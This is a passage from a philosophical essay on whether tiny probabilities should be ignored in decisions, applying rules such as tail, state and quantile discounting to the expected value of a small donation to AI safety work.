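Greaves and MacAskill make a related argument from road safety. Driving about 500 miles or cycling about 35 carries a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a seatbelt or helmet. The essay *Some thoughts on fanaticism* replies that wearing a seatbelt means giving up almost nothing, whereas the complaint about fanaticism concerns people who give up a great deal for a tiny chance.

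Its other reply is about how to divide up the risk. Suppose a driver ignores any risk below one in a hundred million. Each mile carries a risk of about two in a billion, so if she judges every mile separately, she will never wear a seat belt, even on a 500-mile journey whose total risk she would take seriously. She can avoid this by considering the risk over her whole driving life when she decides whether to make a habit of wearing one. The lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100, far above even Buffon's threshold.

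The same defense applies to airline procedures. If dropping the engine-failure briefing raised the risk of a crash by one in ten million per flight, 30 million flights would produce about three more crashes. Airlines set the procedure for many flights at once, and the danger across all of them isn't remote.

This answer works well for seatbelts and aviation, but it has awkward consequences. In the essay's discussion, a reader asked about someone who will drive only one mile in her life. The author accepted that wearing a belt for that mile might be fanatical, though most people would tell her to put it on. Another reader gave a more modest reason why policies matter. A driver who talks herself out of the belt today can use the same argument tomorrow, so she should consider how today's decision will affect her later ones. She has much more influence over her own future habits than a donor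 has over how the rest of humanity deals with AI.

The reply is also less helpful for voting. Someone who votes in fifteen presidential elections, at the average odds for 2008, has a chance of about 1 in 4 million of ever deciding one, which is still below the regulators' threshold. Regular giving does not lift Shivani above it either. If she gives $10,000 a year for forty years, and her later gifts do as much as the first, her total δ is between 4 × 10⁻⁹ and 3 × 10⁻⁷. A researcher gains nothing from the reply, because the estimate for a career already includes every working day.

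The donor would have to count other people's contributions along with her own to get above a threshold of one in a million. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* does this by treating a $10 donation as part of humanity's whole effort to reduce the risk. It uses a risk reduction of about 10⁻⁵ for $1 billion of spending on AI safety and says that ignoring a probability that high would be implausible, although Buffon's rule would ignore it.

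### Leaving the threshold to each person

Monton thinks the threshold is "subjective within reason", as Kosonen puts it, so not everyone must use his figure. On his view, a threshold of one half would be irrational and an astronomically small one unreasonable, but people may differ between those extremes. The idea is old. The actuarial treatise *On the value of annuities and reversionary payments, with numerous tables* calls Buffon's and Condorcet's fractions arbitrary, but adds that each man might find it useful to determine what risk his own temperament lets him disregard.

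On this view, two reasonable people can agree on every fact about a gift and still disagree about whether it is worth anything. If they both put δ at 10⁻⁹, the gift counts for the one whose threshold is 10⁻¹² and is worthless to the one whose threshold is 10⁻⁶, and neither has made a mistake. But Monton requires each person to use the same threshold in every context, which prevents some special pleading. A donor who ignores AI risk because her chance of affecting it is one in a billion can't cite odds of 1 in 60 million as her reason for voting, unless her threshold falls between the two.

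Letting each person choose a threshold doesn't remove the difficulty that made people want one. Kosonen points out that no threshold seems to exclude all the objectionable gambles and no others. With a threshold just below 1 in 2 quadrillion, a person must still give up any sure benefit, however large, for a 1-in-2-quadrillion chance of a big enough prize. That trade looks hardly better than the same trade at slightly longer odds, which the rule forbids. Kosonen suggests that a vague threshold might soften the problem. Monton proposes letting the weight of a probability shrink smoothly to zero as the probability approaches the threshold. A δ just above t would then count for very little, and the exact position of the threshold would matter less. But the disagreement over where to put the threshold covers eleven orders of magnitude, so smoothing over one or two would not settle it.

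Another objection is to having any threshold at all. Everyone accepts that a 50% chance of success is better than a 49% chance of the same success, and that 1 in 100,000 is better than 1 in 200,000. It is hard to see why this reasoning should stop at a particular probability. In Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, Hayley Clatterbuck compares such a threshold to a physics whose laws change for regions smaller than a breadbox. Physicists can explain why matter behaves differently at very small scales and where the change occurs, and a defender of thresholds needs a similar explanation for probabilities.

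### What the evidence can resolve

Clatterbuck looks for a threshold in the limits of human knowledge. At a well-run casino, a gambler knows that a roulette wheel has an 18-in-38 chance of landing on red. At an unfamiliar casino, he might think it equally likely that the wheel is fair or that someone has rigged it never to land on red. His probability for red is then ½ × 18/38 + ½ × 0, or about 24%, which partly reflects his ignorance about the wheel. Clatterbuck defends ignoring small probabilities only when they come from this sort of ignorance. Her argument gives no reason to ignore the chance of fifty tails from a fair coin, because anybody can calculate it. It could apply to the chance that a mugger has magic powers, since any estimate of that would reflect ignorance.

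Clatterbuck's central idea is that evidence has a limited resolution. A ruler marked only in centimetres can show that a board is between 10 and 11 cm wide, but not whether it is 10.4 or 10.6. Similarly, evidence can be too coarse to distinguish a probability of one in a billion from zero, and a person may then treat it as zero. The threshold depends on the quality of the evidence, but the principles of good decision-making are the same above and below it. She offers a way to set the width of the margin around zero that Nicholas J. J. Smith defended.

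Monton makes a similar argument about muggers. Suppose one mugger promises $1 billion in exchange for a wallet, and a second might come along later and promise $2 billion. Whether to give the first mugger the wallet depends on whether the second is more than half as likely to turn up and pay as the first is to pay. Nobody can compare such remote possibilities that finely, so Monton concludes that the best policy is to ignore them all.

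δ at first seems to be the kind of number this argument should exclude. The economist Reinhard Selten, quoted by Hey and colleagues, remarked that there are usually no good theoretical reasons for setting a very small probability at 10⁻⁵ rather than 10⁻¹⁰. The estimates of δ cover almost exactly that range. No forecaster can tell a 10% risk of catastrophe from a 9.9999999% risk.

Shivani estimates δ by multiplying three factors, not by subtracting one forecast from another, so she can know that a difference exists even when it is too small to measure. In the same way, a driver who loads a one-kilogram parcel onto a lorry knows that the lorry is a kilogram heavier, even if the weighbridge is too crude to register it. By far the smallest factor in her lowest estimate is her $10,000 as a share of a billion dollars, which is simple arithmetic. The other two factors are guesses, but neither is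 tiny. If the evidence is too poor to show that safety work reduces the risk at all, this is as true of the whole billion dollars as of her $10,000. Poor evidence is therefore an objection to AI safety work in general and gives no special reason to dismiss small contributions.

The case for rounding down is stronger when acting could do harm. Clatterbuck considers a missile with some unknown chance, between zero and 1 in 900 million, of deflecting an asteroid that is about to hit the Earth. If the only possible mistakes are wasting a missile and losing the planet, she thinks it better to act on a figure towards the top of the range than to round down. Rounding down is easier to defend if terrorists might also steal the missile and use it to steer an asteroid towards the Earth, because a small error in either probability could reverse the decision. She applies the same caution to new technology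 meant to prevent an AI catastrophe, which might hasten one instead. A donor who can't tell whether a project would do more to make AI safe or to speed up AI development therefore has a case for setting the project's δ to zero. The case is much weaker for work that is very unlikely to backfire.

Clatterbuck admits that some arbitrariness remains. If a person is 75% confident that a probability is high enough to matter, the theory doesn't settle whether that is enough confidence. The theory may also permit people to ignore too much. Almost any unlikely event has a probability of zero on some model of the world that a person can't rule out, and if that were enough to justify ignoring it, people could ignore almost any unlikely event.

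### Events that would need explaining

Martin Smith proposes replacing the probability threshold with a different test. He would drive to the pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend with a headache, despite the small chance of killing someone on the way, but he would not get them by entering an innocent person in a lottery where one marked ticket means death. Smith thinks running the lottery would be wrong however many tickets there were, even though with enough tickets it would be less likely to kill someone than the drive. Gibbon's question to Buffon relied on the same intuition.

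Smith argues that the two deaths differ in how abnormal they would be. A death caused by the drive would need a special explanation, such as failed brakes or a driver who lost consciousness, but the draw of the marked ticket would not, since it could come up as easily as any other. He ranks outcomes by how much explanation they would need, starting at 0 for perfectly normal ones, and allows people to ignore those above a chosen rank. They then weigh the remaining outcomes by probability in the usual way. Somebody still has to choose the rank, but no outcome of a fair lottery can exceed it. One ticket must be drawn and none would be stranger than another, so every ticket has rank 0.

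This test distinguishes Shivani's case from Pascal's without relying on how small their probabilities are. A mugger having magic powers would need a lot of explanation. But if Shivani's gift matters only when it contains the tipping point for AI safety spending, it is like a lottery ticket. The tipping point falling in her $10,000 would be no stranger than its falling in any other $10,000, so she can't dismiss her gift merely because there are so many others.

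The answer depends instead on how abnormal an AI catastrophe would be, and how abnormal it would be for another billion dollars to prevent one. Someone who thinks that a race between companies to build systems they can't control will naturally end in disaster would rank catastrophe low in abnormality. If someone thinks catastrophe would take a bizarre series of failures, they could rank it high and ignore it, even while putting its probability at 5%.

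Smith acknowledges that his theory can go wrong in such cases. He describes a damaged building whose roof rests on 20 supports and will fall if any one of them fails. Engineers have tested every support, so any failure would need explaining. On his ranking, a collapse is only as abnormal as the least abnormal way it could happen. It would therefore need explaining too, and a prospective tenant might be entitled to ignore it. But if each support independently has a 1% chance of failing, the roof has an 18% chance of collapsing. Smith could set the cut-off high enough to include the collapse, but he concedes that doing so just for this case would look ad hoc. AI development could have the same structure if many companies ran powerful systems, each with well-tested safeguards, and a single failure were enough to cause a catastrophe.

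## Deciding which probability is compared with the threshold

The comparisons so far have been directly between δ and t. Some discounting rules don't compare these two directly, and under some of those rules even a very small donation to AI safety keeps its full value.

### One donation and four futures

Suppose a donor thinks the future will go one of four ways, and that a donation would move a probability of 10⁻⁸ from extinction to ordinary survival.

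| Future | Without the donation | With the donation |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than extinction | 1% | 1% |
| Extinction | 10% | 9.999999% |
| Ordinary survival | 59% | 59.000001% |
| Flourishing | 30% | 30% |

These numbers are invented, though the 10% matches the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of the existential risk from AI over the next century. The threshold is Buffon's 1 in 10,000, so δ is one ten-thousandth of t.

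To estimate the number of lives at stake, suppose ordinary survival means another 87,000 years on Earth, with a steady population of 11 billion people who each live for 80 years. Kosonen uses these figures for a future without space settlement or digital minds, and they come to about 12 trillion lives. The donation's expected value is then 10⁻⁸ × 12 trillion = 120,000 lives.

### Naive discounting

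Naive discounting ignores each outcome whose own probability is below the threshold t. To apply it, the donor lists an option's possible outcomes, removes those with probabilities below t, scales up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1, and calculates the expected value. The donor then does the same for the other option and picks the one with the higher expected value.

In the example, the least likely future has a probability of 1%, which is a hundred times t, so the donor strikes out nothing and the donation keeps its full value of 120,000 lives. The size of δ doesn't matter, because δ is the difference between two probabilities of extinction, and the donor compares each of those with t separately. The donation would lose its value only if extinction had a probability below 1 in 10,000, because the donor would then strike extinction out of both columns.

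This verdict depends on treating extinction as a single outcome. Suppose the risk is the same in every month of the coming century. If the donor lists extinction separately for each year, every entry has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and stays on the list. If the donor lists it by month, every entry has a probability of 1 in 12,000, and naive discounting removes all 1,200 of them. The donor then ignores a 10% risk of extinction only because the list is longer. The donor could divide up survival and flourishing in the same way until no outcome was left. Kosonen calls this the outcome individuation problem and illustrates it with extinctions dated to the hour.

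Treating two outcomes as different only if the donor prefers one to the other doesn't solve the problem. Extinction in March is a little worse than extinction in April, because billions of people lose a month of life, so extinction in each month still counts as a separate outcome. Kosonen points out that the rule could then ignore extinction however high its total probability was, and calls that absurd. Lowering the threshold until some outcomes stay on the list works in many cases, but not for an idealised dart thrown at a board on which every point has a different value. The dart may have a probability of zero of hitting any particular point, so any threshold above zero would still exclude every outcome.

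Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a lottery with the same structure. A machine picks a whole number at random between −1 and a very large number, and the player receives that many dollars. If the top number is 20,000, the player wins about $10,000 on average and can lose at most $1, so the game is clearly worth playing. Yet each result has a probability of 1 in 20,002, so someone who ignores every result with a probability below 1 in 10,000 has none left to consider.

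*Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) describes two more sophisticated repairs. One is to ignore only outcomes many times less likely than the most likely one. This doesn't help with the monthly list, since ordinary survival is about 7,000 times as likely as extinction in any given month. If "many times" means a thousand, the rule still ignores extinction in all 1,200 months. The other repair is to delete the least likely outcomes only until their combined probability reaches t. That works much better here, because the donor can delete one month of extinction and must keep the other 1,199. But it gives no guidance in Pruss's lottery, where all the results are equally unlikely. Deleting the smallest prizes first would make the game look slightly better than it is, and deleting the largest first would make it look slightly worse.

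### Tail discounting

Tail discounting ranks outcomes to determine which to delete. Kosonen takes the idea from Beckstead and Thomas's *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* and develops it in four steps.

1. Order the possible outcomes of an option from worst to best.
2. Cut a slice of probability of size t from the bottom of the order and another from the top. If an outcome is only partly inside a slice, remove only that part.
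3. Divide the remaining probabilities by 1 − 2t, so that they add up to one.
4. Work out the expected value.

In the example, the bottom slice comes entirely from the future worse than extinction, whose probability falls from 1% to 0.99%. The top slice comes entirely from flourishing, which falls from 30% to 29.99%. Neither slice includes any of the probability of extinction or ordinary survival, so the donation still moves 10⁻⁸ from extinction to ordinary survival. The division in the third step raises the donation's value very slightly, from 120,000 lives to 120,000 / 0.9998, or about 120,024.

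The four futures can be placed on a line of percentiles, with the worst future from 0 to 1, extinction from 1 to 11, ordinary survival from 11 to 70, and flourishing from 70 to 100. The donation moves the border between extinction and survival from 11 to 10.999999. Tail discounting removes only what lies below 0.01 or above 99.99, and the border is far from both.

Kosonen states the same condition as a test for whether an outcome is *normal*. The chance of an outcome at least as good and the chance of one at least as bad must both be above the threshold. Extinction passes easily, because the chance of an outcome at least as good is 99% and the chance of one at least as bad is 11%.

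Tail discounting would ignore the donor's shift if extinction lay wholly inside the bottom slice, as it would if nothing could be worse than extinction and its probability were, say, 1 in 20,000. But if the donor also expects a 1% chance of something worse, the bottom slice falls on that instead, and even a 1-in-20,000 chance of extinction counts in full. Kosonen thinks the chance of a future worse than extinction is far from negligible, given how much people and animals may suffer. On that view, tail discounting leaves room for efforts to prevent very unlikely extinctions, such as those caused by asteroids. It could also ignore the shift because it fell inside the top slice, but only if survival and flourishing together had a probability below 1 in 10,000.

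Dividing outcomes more finely changes none of this. If the donor lists extinction by month, the 1,200 entries still fall between the worst future and ordinary survival, so the two slices remove exactly what they did before.

Tail discounting can still reduce the stakes. The best futures, with colonies across the galaxy or vast numbers of digital minds, may be so improbable that they fall within the top slice of outcomes, which the rule ignores. Bostrom's estimate of 10⁵² lives would then not count. The 12 trillion lives in the example do not depend on such futures, so the donation keeps its value.

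Pruss proposes a gentler version that rounds extreme outcomes instead of deleting them. He marks off a slice with half the threshold probability at each end of the range of outcomes, and replaces any value beyond a cut with the value at that cut. In his lottery, with a top prize of $20,000, a player would count that prize as $19,999 and the $1 loss as zero, and leave every other result unchanged. In the donor's case the rounding changes nothing, because all the outcomes within each slice already have the same value, so the donation is worth 120,000 lives, as it is by expected value.

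A drawback of this tolerance is that tail discounting can require Pascal to pay the mugger after all, as Kosonen notes. This happens if Pascal already has a reasonable chance of something as good as 1,000 quadrillion happy days for some unrelated reason, for example because he thinks he has a fair chance of going to heaven. A reward that large then falls in the middle of his order of outcomes instead of in the top slice, so the tiny extra chance of it that the mugger offers counts in full. Many people adopted discounting to refuse such offers, and they may feel that this version misses the point.

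### State discounting

Their complaint is that Pascal is almost certain to get nothing for his money. State discounting addresses this directly by applying the threshold to states of the world. A state is a way the world might be that, together with the option chosen, determines the outcome. The rule removes every state with a probability below t, scales up the probabilities of the rest, and compares the options across the states that remain.

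Kosonen applies it to Shivani's $10,000 donation by sorting states according to whether the donation changes anything. In the table below, the first row of probabilities is Kosonen's and the second is for the donation in the example.

| | Catastrophe either way | Difference-making state | No catastrophe either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability for Shivani | about 0.001 | 10⁻¹⁰ | about 0.999 |
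| Probability in the example | 0.09999999 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.9 |
| Result of donating | Catastrophe | No catastrophe | No catastrophe |
| Result of doing nothing | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | No catastrophe |

The middle column is the difference-making state, which has probability δ and in which the catastrophe happens if one does nothing but not if one acts. At a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the rule deletes this column. Donating and doing nothing have the same results in the two remaining columns, so the donation's expected value falls from 120,000 lives to zero. Comparing δ directly with t amounts to using this rule.

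Kosonen's version uses the deleted states to break ties, so a donation that cost nothing would still be slightly better than doing nothing. But if the money could instead save two people from malaria for certain, there is no tie, and state discounting recommends saving them.

Three versions of the rule sort the states differently. The one above compares each act separately with doing nothing, another compares the available acts two at a time, and a third compares all of them at once. All three delete the state in which the donation prevents a catastrophe, though they can give different results in other cases, and each gives inconsistent advice in some cases.

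State discounting has its own individuation problem. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, imagines two military commanders, Boris and Doris, who each want to test a missile and have an absolute duty not to kill civilians. Each missile has a 0.004 probability of malfunctioning, and the threshold is 0.003. If Boris's missile malfunctions, it will hit a building with 100 people inside. If Doris's does, it is equally likely to hit a building with 99 people or one with 101. Boris has one bad state with a probability of 0.004, so he must consider it and not fire. Doris has two bad states, each with a probability of 0.002, so she can ignore both and fire. Each test would kill 0.4 people on average.

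Choosing a better description won't remove the difference, because the two commanders face different possibilities. Barrington adds that a risk can be ignored in this way however large it is. If enough buildings of different sizes stood in the missile's path, Doris could ignore a malfunction that was almost certain.

Defining the states in Kosonen's table by whether an AI catastrophe happens, rather than by how it happens or how much it destroys, needs a justification. Sorting states by the value of their outcomes would be less arbitrary, but catastrophes differ in value, so this could split them into many improbable states. Suppose a government programme has a 5% chance of preventing an AI catastrophe, made up of 1,000 equally likely scenarios with slightly different stakes. Each scenario has a probability of 1 in 20,000, so state discounting would delete them all and treat a highly promising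 programme as worthless. Limiting the total deletion to t would prevent this, since the rule could then delete only two of the thousand scenarios. The donation would still be treated as worthless, because the state in which it makes a difference is so improbable that it would be among the first deleted.

### Trimming the differences instead

The rule Kosonen calls baseline tail discounting ignores negligible chances of making a difference and depends less on how the states are divided. It trims the distribution of differences between acting and doing nothing, whereas tail discounting trims the distribution of outcomes.

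The donor first works out, for each state, how much better or worse things go with the donation than without it. In the example, ignoring what the donation costs, the difference is 12 trillion lives with probability 10⁻⁸ and zero otherwise. The donor then orders these differences from the greatest loss to the greatest gain and removes a slice of probability t from each end. Since t is ten thousand times the probability of the gain, the top slice contains the whole gain, and the donation is worth nothing.

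The government programme does much better. Its 1,000 scenarios all lie at the top of the order, where together they take up 5% of the probability. The top slice removes two of them and leaves 998. More generally, if a contribution has a probability δ of preventing a loss of V and no chance of doing harm, its value under baseline tail discounting is

(δ − t) × V / (1 − 2t) when δ is greater than t, and zero otherwise.

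A contribution whose δ is 1 in 5,000, twice the threshold t, therefore keeps about half its value. Under state discounting, a contribution gets full credit as soon as δ reaches t. Baseline tail discounting has no such jump, so a small error in δ near the threshold matters less.

It also leads Pascal to refuse the mugger more reliably. His hopes of heaven do not affect the calculation, because they are the same whether he pays or not. Paying has only a 10⁻¹⁶ probability of changing his prospects, and discarding the top slice removes that chance.

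| Rule | Probability that has to reach t | Its size in the example | The donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive discounting | The probability of extinction | 10% | Counts |
| Tail discounting | The probability of extinction or worse, and of extinction or better | 11% and 99% | Counts |
| State discounting | The probability that the donation decides the outcome | 10⁻⁸ | Ignored |
| Baseline tail discounting | The probability that the donation gains at least this much | 10⁻⁸ | Ignored |

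### A small probability or a small change

Tarsney argues that describing the donor's situation as a tiny chance of a huge gain is a mistake. He contrasts two kinds of choice, which are easiest to follow using numbers and a person who values every dollar equally.

In one choice, the person can have $1 for certain or a 2-in-a-million chance of $1 million, which has an expected value of $2. In the other choice, the person already has about an even chance of $1 million. One option gives a 49.9999% chance of the million plus a certain $1, and the other gives a 50.0001% chance of the million without the extra dollar. The riskier option is also worth $1 more on average here, $500,001 rather than $500,000. No outcome in this second choice is improbable, but the two options' chances of the million differ by only 2 in a million.

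Tarsney thinks real decisions almost always resemble the second choice. Even without one particular vote, a candidate has a middling chance of winning, and the vote raises it slightly. Similarly, humanity has a substantial chance of dying out and a substantial chance of surviving whether or not one particular donor gives, and the donation shifts a little probability between them.

With t at 1 in 10,000, tail discounting removes the 2-in-a-million chance in the first choice and recommends the sure dollar. In the second choice, it trims a little from each tail and still recommends giving up the dollar for the better odds. Tarsney concludes that when the chance of extinction is around a half, tail discounting is just as fanatical as ordinary expected value. A donor who wants to give to AI safety may welcome this, but someone who turned to discounting because such trades seemed wrong will not.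 Tarsney believes that people who dislike the gamble in the first choice will also dislike the one in the second.

He suggests that people think of voting and existential risk in terms of tiny probabilities because they focus on the difference they make. He thinks that what ought to matter in the end is "not the difference we make but how well things actually turn out." If he is right, rules that compare the chance of making a difference with the threshold use the wrong probability. The people whose lives are at stake face a risk of 10% or 9.999999%, and it doesn't matter to them whose money reduced it.

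The second choice also shows how odd those rules can be. Its description so far doesn't specify the states in which each option pays the million. Suppose the sure-dollar option pays it if a coin lands heads, which has a probability of 49.9999%, and the gamble pays it if the same coin lands tails. Both states are likely, so state discounting deletes neither and recommends the gamble. Now suppose both options pay the million on heads, and the gamble also pays it on a tiny part of tails, with a probability of 2 in a million. State discounting deletes that tiny part and recommends the sure dollar, even though each option offers the same chances of the same prizes as before.

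A defender of state discounting can reply that the two arrangements do feel different. When both options pay on heads, a person who gives up the dollar almost certainly gets nothing for it. When the options pay on opposite sides of the coin, the choice matters enormously, so it isn't strange to care which side is slightly more likely. This reasonably explains why people find the donor's position uncomfortable, but a donor who relies on it has to know which of the two arrangements an AI safety donation resembles.

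### If small acts redraw history

In Kosonen's three-state table, the world goes the same way with or without the donation, except in one case in a hundred million. That may not be true, because a donation changes when a few people send emails, take meetings and travel, and these small disturbances may grow until the future contains different people making different decisions. Tarsney raises this possibility in a footnote, writing that if history is that sensitive, perhaps every choice has a substantial chance of causing an existential catastrophe and an almost exactly equal chance of preventing one.

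He gives no figures, so this calculation is only an illustration. Suppose that any act changes later history so much that whether a catastrophe happens with the donation is independent of whether it would have happened without it. Suppose also that the chance of catastrophe is 10% without the donation and 9.999999% with it. Multiplying the probabilities gives the chance of each of the four possible states.

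| | Catastrophe with the donation | No catastrophe with the donation |
|---|---|---|
| **Catastrophe without it** | 0.9999999% | 9.0000001% |
| **No catastrophe without it** | 8.9999991% | 81.0000009% |

The donation has just over a 9% chance of averting a catastrophe and just under a 9% chance of causing one. The difference is 0.000001 of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, the same δ as before. But every state's probability is now far above the threshold, so state discounting deletes none of them and the donation recovers its full value of 120,000 lives. Baseline tail discounting gives almost the same answer, because it trims 0.01 of a percentage point from both the gains and the losses, leaving the 10⁻⁸ difference between them.

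Complete independence is surely too strong an assumption. Much of the 10% may reflect ignorance about facts that are already settled, such as how hard it is to control a very capable AI system. If those facts make a catastrophe inevitable, or impossible, changing somebody's travel plans won't alter that. But the argument can work even if small disturbances rarely matter. Suppose they can redraw the outcome in only a fraction r of the possible worlds, and that the risk in those worlds is also 10%. The chance of averting a catastrophe is then about r × 9%, which reaches Buffon's threshold when r is only 1 in 900. With a threshold of one in a million, 1 in 90,000 is enough. To be sure that state discounting deletes the donation's benefit, a person would have to be very confident that luck plays no part in how AI turns out.

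Someone who wants to keep the original verdict might count only the catastrophes that the donation averts in the intended way, by paying for research that works. This is appealing because the 9% chance of averting a catastrophe is nearly all luck, for which a donor can hardly claim credit. But the donor would then have to separate the catastrophes that the research prevented from those that any small disturbance would have prevented. Earlier, the donor sorted states only by whether a catastrophe happened, and now must also sort them by how that result came about. This is the individuation problem again, and the rule does not determine which way of sorting is correct.

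Sensitivity doesn't help the donor much either. If it lets the donation survive state discounting, it does the same for every other act that might affect the risk. Balfour's stranger in the pub could argue that buying him a pint changes history too, and that if there is any reason to think the pint lowers the chance of extinction, even by one part in a trillion, that advantage counts in full. State discounting would then give the same advice about existential risk as expected value, and would no longer block the arguments it was meant to.

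### Comparing percentiles

A donor who agrees with Tarsney and cares only about how things turn out does not have to count the donation. Tarsney describes a rule, quantile discounting, that uses only the probabilities of outcomes and still ignores it. To apply the rule, a person lines up the outcomes of each option from worst to best and compares the options percentile by percentile. An option loses if it is ahead over a range of percentiles no wider than t while its rival is ahead over a sufficiently wide range. The rule ignores how far ahead either option is at any point.

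Suppose the choice is between the donation and saving two people from malaria for certain. The donation gives a better result only in the range between 10.999999 and 11, where it replaces extinction with survival. Everywhere else, saving two people gives a slightly better result. The range has a width of 10⁻⁸, far below the threshold, so quantile discounting favors saving the two people. This would still be true if the chance of extinction were 50%, and whether or not small acts change the course of history, because neither affects the width of the range.

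Of the rules considered here, this one comes closest to what people seem to want when they object to giving up a sure benefit for a tiny change in the odds of survival. But Tarsney does not recommend it, because following it can lead to circular preferences.

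## Counting one person's probability or the whole group's

State discounting ignores a small donation because one donor is so unlikely to decide whether a catastrophe happens. But thousands of people may be in the same position, and together they may have a good chance of deciding it. We can apply a discounting rule to each person's probability or to the whole group's, and the choice can reverse the result.

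### The asteroid case

Kosonen describes an asteroid that is almost certain to hit the Earth unless somebody stops it. Many people each control a defence system. Any one system has only a tiny chance of hitting the asteroid, but if enough people fire, one of them will probably succeed. Firing leaves each person slightly worse off. Someone who uses state discounting ignores the tiny chance that her own shot saves the Earth, so firing seems to her to have only a downside, and she doesn't fire. Everyone else reasons the same way, so the asteroid hits the Earth.

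The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell has a version with numbers, which Hayley Clatterbuck discusses for Rethink Priorities. A billion moderately costly acts could each independently lower the risk of extinction by one in a billion, and everybody ignores probabilities below one in 100 million. Suppose each act is the launch of a missile with a one-in-a-billion chance of hitting. If people launch all N = 1 billion of them, the chance of at least one hit is

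1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)ᴺ ≈ 63%.

With eight billion people at risk, a missile launched on its own saves eight lives in expectation. If everyone else launches too, one more missile matters only if all the others miss. There is a 37% chance of that, so the extra missile still saves about three lives in expectation. People who maximise expected value would make a moderate sacrifice to launch it, but people who ignore probabilities below one in 100 million would not.

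The philosopher Derek Parfit called such cases Each-We dilemmas. In 1984 he wrote that a theory faces them if people can each do better by its standards and so make the group do worse by those same standards, or the other way round. Everyone in Chappell's case follows the discounting rule correctly, but together they throw away a 63% chance of saving the Earth, which is too large for one person to ignore under the same rule. In a prisoner's dilemma, two suspects betray each other because each cares only about his own sentence, and both get longer sentences than if they had kept quiet. The people with missiles, by contrast, can face their dilemma even if they are perfectly altruistic and agree about everything.

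Tail discounting does somewhat better here. If survival is the best possible outcome and nobody else launches, the first missile's contribution falls entirely within the top slice of probability, which the rule ignores. But if a person expects ten others to launch, those missiles already fill that slice, so the rule counts the eleventh. A population of tail discounters could therefore save the Earth or fail to, depending on what they expected each other to do.

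### Lowering the threshold or pooling the choices

Kosonen argues that discounters can avoid these dilemmas only by accepting a principle called collective difference-making. Under this principle, people should consider other people's choices and ask whether the group has a non-negligible chance of making a difference.

On one reading, people choose a threshold low enough that Each-We dilemmas do not arise, and lower it again if they do. In Chappell's case it would have to be below 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, so that people still launch when everyone else does. If all eight billion people alive had missiles, each with a one-in-eight-billion chance, it would have to be below about 4.6 × 10⁻¹¹. A threshold just below that figure would count Shivani's lowest δ, 10⁻¹⁰, and ignore Pascal's credence of 10⁻¹⁶ in the mugger. But this result depends on how many people there are. If 10¹⁶ people, most of them not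 yet born, could each contribute a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of preventing some disaster, the threshold would have to fall below 10⁻¹⁶, and Pascal would have to pay the mugger. A large enough group could face a dilemma under any threshold above zero.

The other reading keeps the same threshold but applies it to the group's choices taken together. If the probability that the group makes a difference is above t, nobody in the group should ignore their own small chance of doing so. Each person reasons as if she faced everyone's choices herself, one after another. She still counts only her own contribution, so Shivani's δ remains 10⁻¹⁰, but she may now include it. With 12 trillion future lives at stake, her $10,000 is worth 1,200 lives in expectation, compared with the two it could save from malaria.

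### The total for AI safety

Kosonen takes the group's contribution to be $1 billion of spending. On Greaves and MacAskill's inputs, that lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, which is above Condorcet's threshold but only a tenth of Buffon's. Whether the group's work passes a given threshold therefore depends on how much spending is counted together.

| Threshold | Spending needed to reach it | Number of $10,000 gifts |
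|---|---|---|
| Regulators, 1 in a million | $100 million | 10,000 |
| Condorcet, 1 in 144,768 | $690 million | 69,000 |
| Buffon, 1 in 10,000 | $10 billion | 1 million |

The last row is optimistic because it assumes that the tenth billion dollars does as much good as the first. Funders expect to give about $1.85 billion to AI safety in 2026, so a single year's giving is enough to pass Condorcet's threshold but not Buffon's. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* gives the example of a $10 donation that is part of a trillion-dollar effort, which is more than 500 times the expected total for 2026.

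Careers reach the thresholds more easily. In the logarithmic model, 5,000 people together lower the risk by 14.8 percentage points, more than a thousand times Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000. Even in the low case of the headcount estimate, the field has a 1% chance of lowering the risk by one percentage point, which comes to exactly 1 in 10,000.

### Why the group's chance should matter to one person

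Pooling gives the right answer about the missiles, but nobody controls the group's total, so it isn't obvious why one person should base a decision on it. Kosonen collects several possible reasons from other parts of philosophy.

Alexander Dietz holds that groups have reasons to act, just as individuals do, even if their members have never coordinated and never will. The people with missiles would together have a reason to stop the asteroid. If a group's reasons carry over to its members, each of them has a reason to do her part. It is doubtful that they carry over when the others will not cooperate, since it is hard to see the point of doing one's part in a plan that nobody else is carrying out. This doubt applies less to AI safety donors, because thousands of people are already working on the problem. But Shivani could also join the people fighting malaria, who together make an enormous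 difference. She has a group reason to support each cause and needs some way to compare them. If she compares them by what her own gift would add, she is multiplying δ by the stakes again, and the group no longer affects the comparison.

Julia Nefsky argues that an act can help bring about an outcome without making a difference to whether it happens. For this to be possible, the outcome must be uncertain and depend partly on whether enough people act, and it must be uncertain whether enough of them will. A vote for the better candidate helps in this sense, though it will almost certainly not decide the election. Kosonen extends the idea to the asteroid but is unsure that Nefsky would, because each missile has its own chance of success whatever other people do. Unlike votes for a winning candidate, missiles that miss contribute nothing to the outcome.

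In AI safety, money that builds the field up to the size it needs is like a vote, while a grant for an unusual research idea is more like a missile. Nefsky's account supports the first more clearly, but it doesn't settle how strong the reason to give is, since a gift of $1 helps in the same sense as a gift of $10,000.

A third justification comes from rule-consequentialism, which tells people to follow the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. A rule of launching has better consequences than a rule of standing aside, and Kosonen presumes that a rule of reducing existential risk would also do well. But nobody can choose the rules other people follow. If everyone else stands aside, a person who launches has given something up for a one-in-a-billion chance, which her own discounting rule treats as worthless. The rule that does best in the asteroid case is also to maximise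 expected value, so someone who chooses decision rules by what would happen if everybody adopted them may have no reason to keep a discounting rule at all.

Evidential decision theory offers a reason that depends less on cooperation. It ranks acts by the outcomes a person should expect given that she chooses them, while causal decision theory counts only what the act itself causes. If the other people with missiles think much as she does, her decision to launch is evidence that many of them will launch too. Even weak evidence can be enough to reach the threshold of one in 100 million. Her own missile has a one-in-a-billion chance of hitting, so if few others would otherwise launch, her decision only has to raise the number of others she expects to launch by nine.

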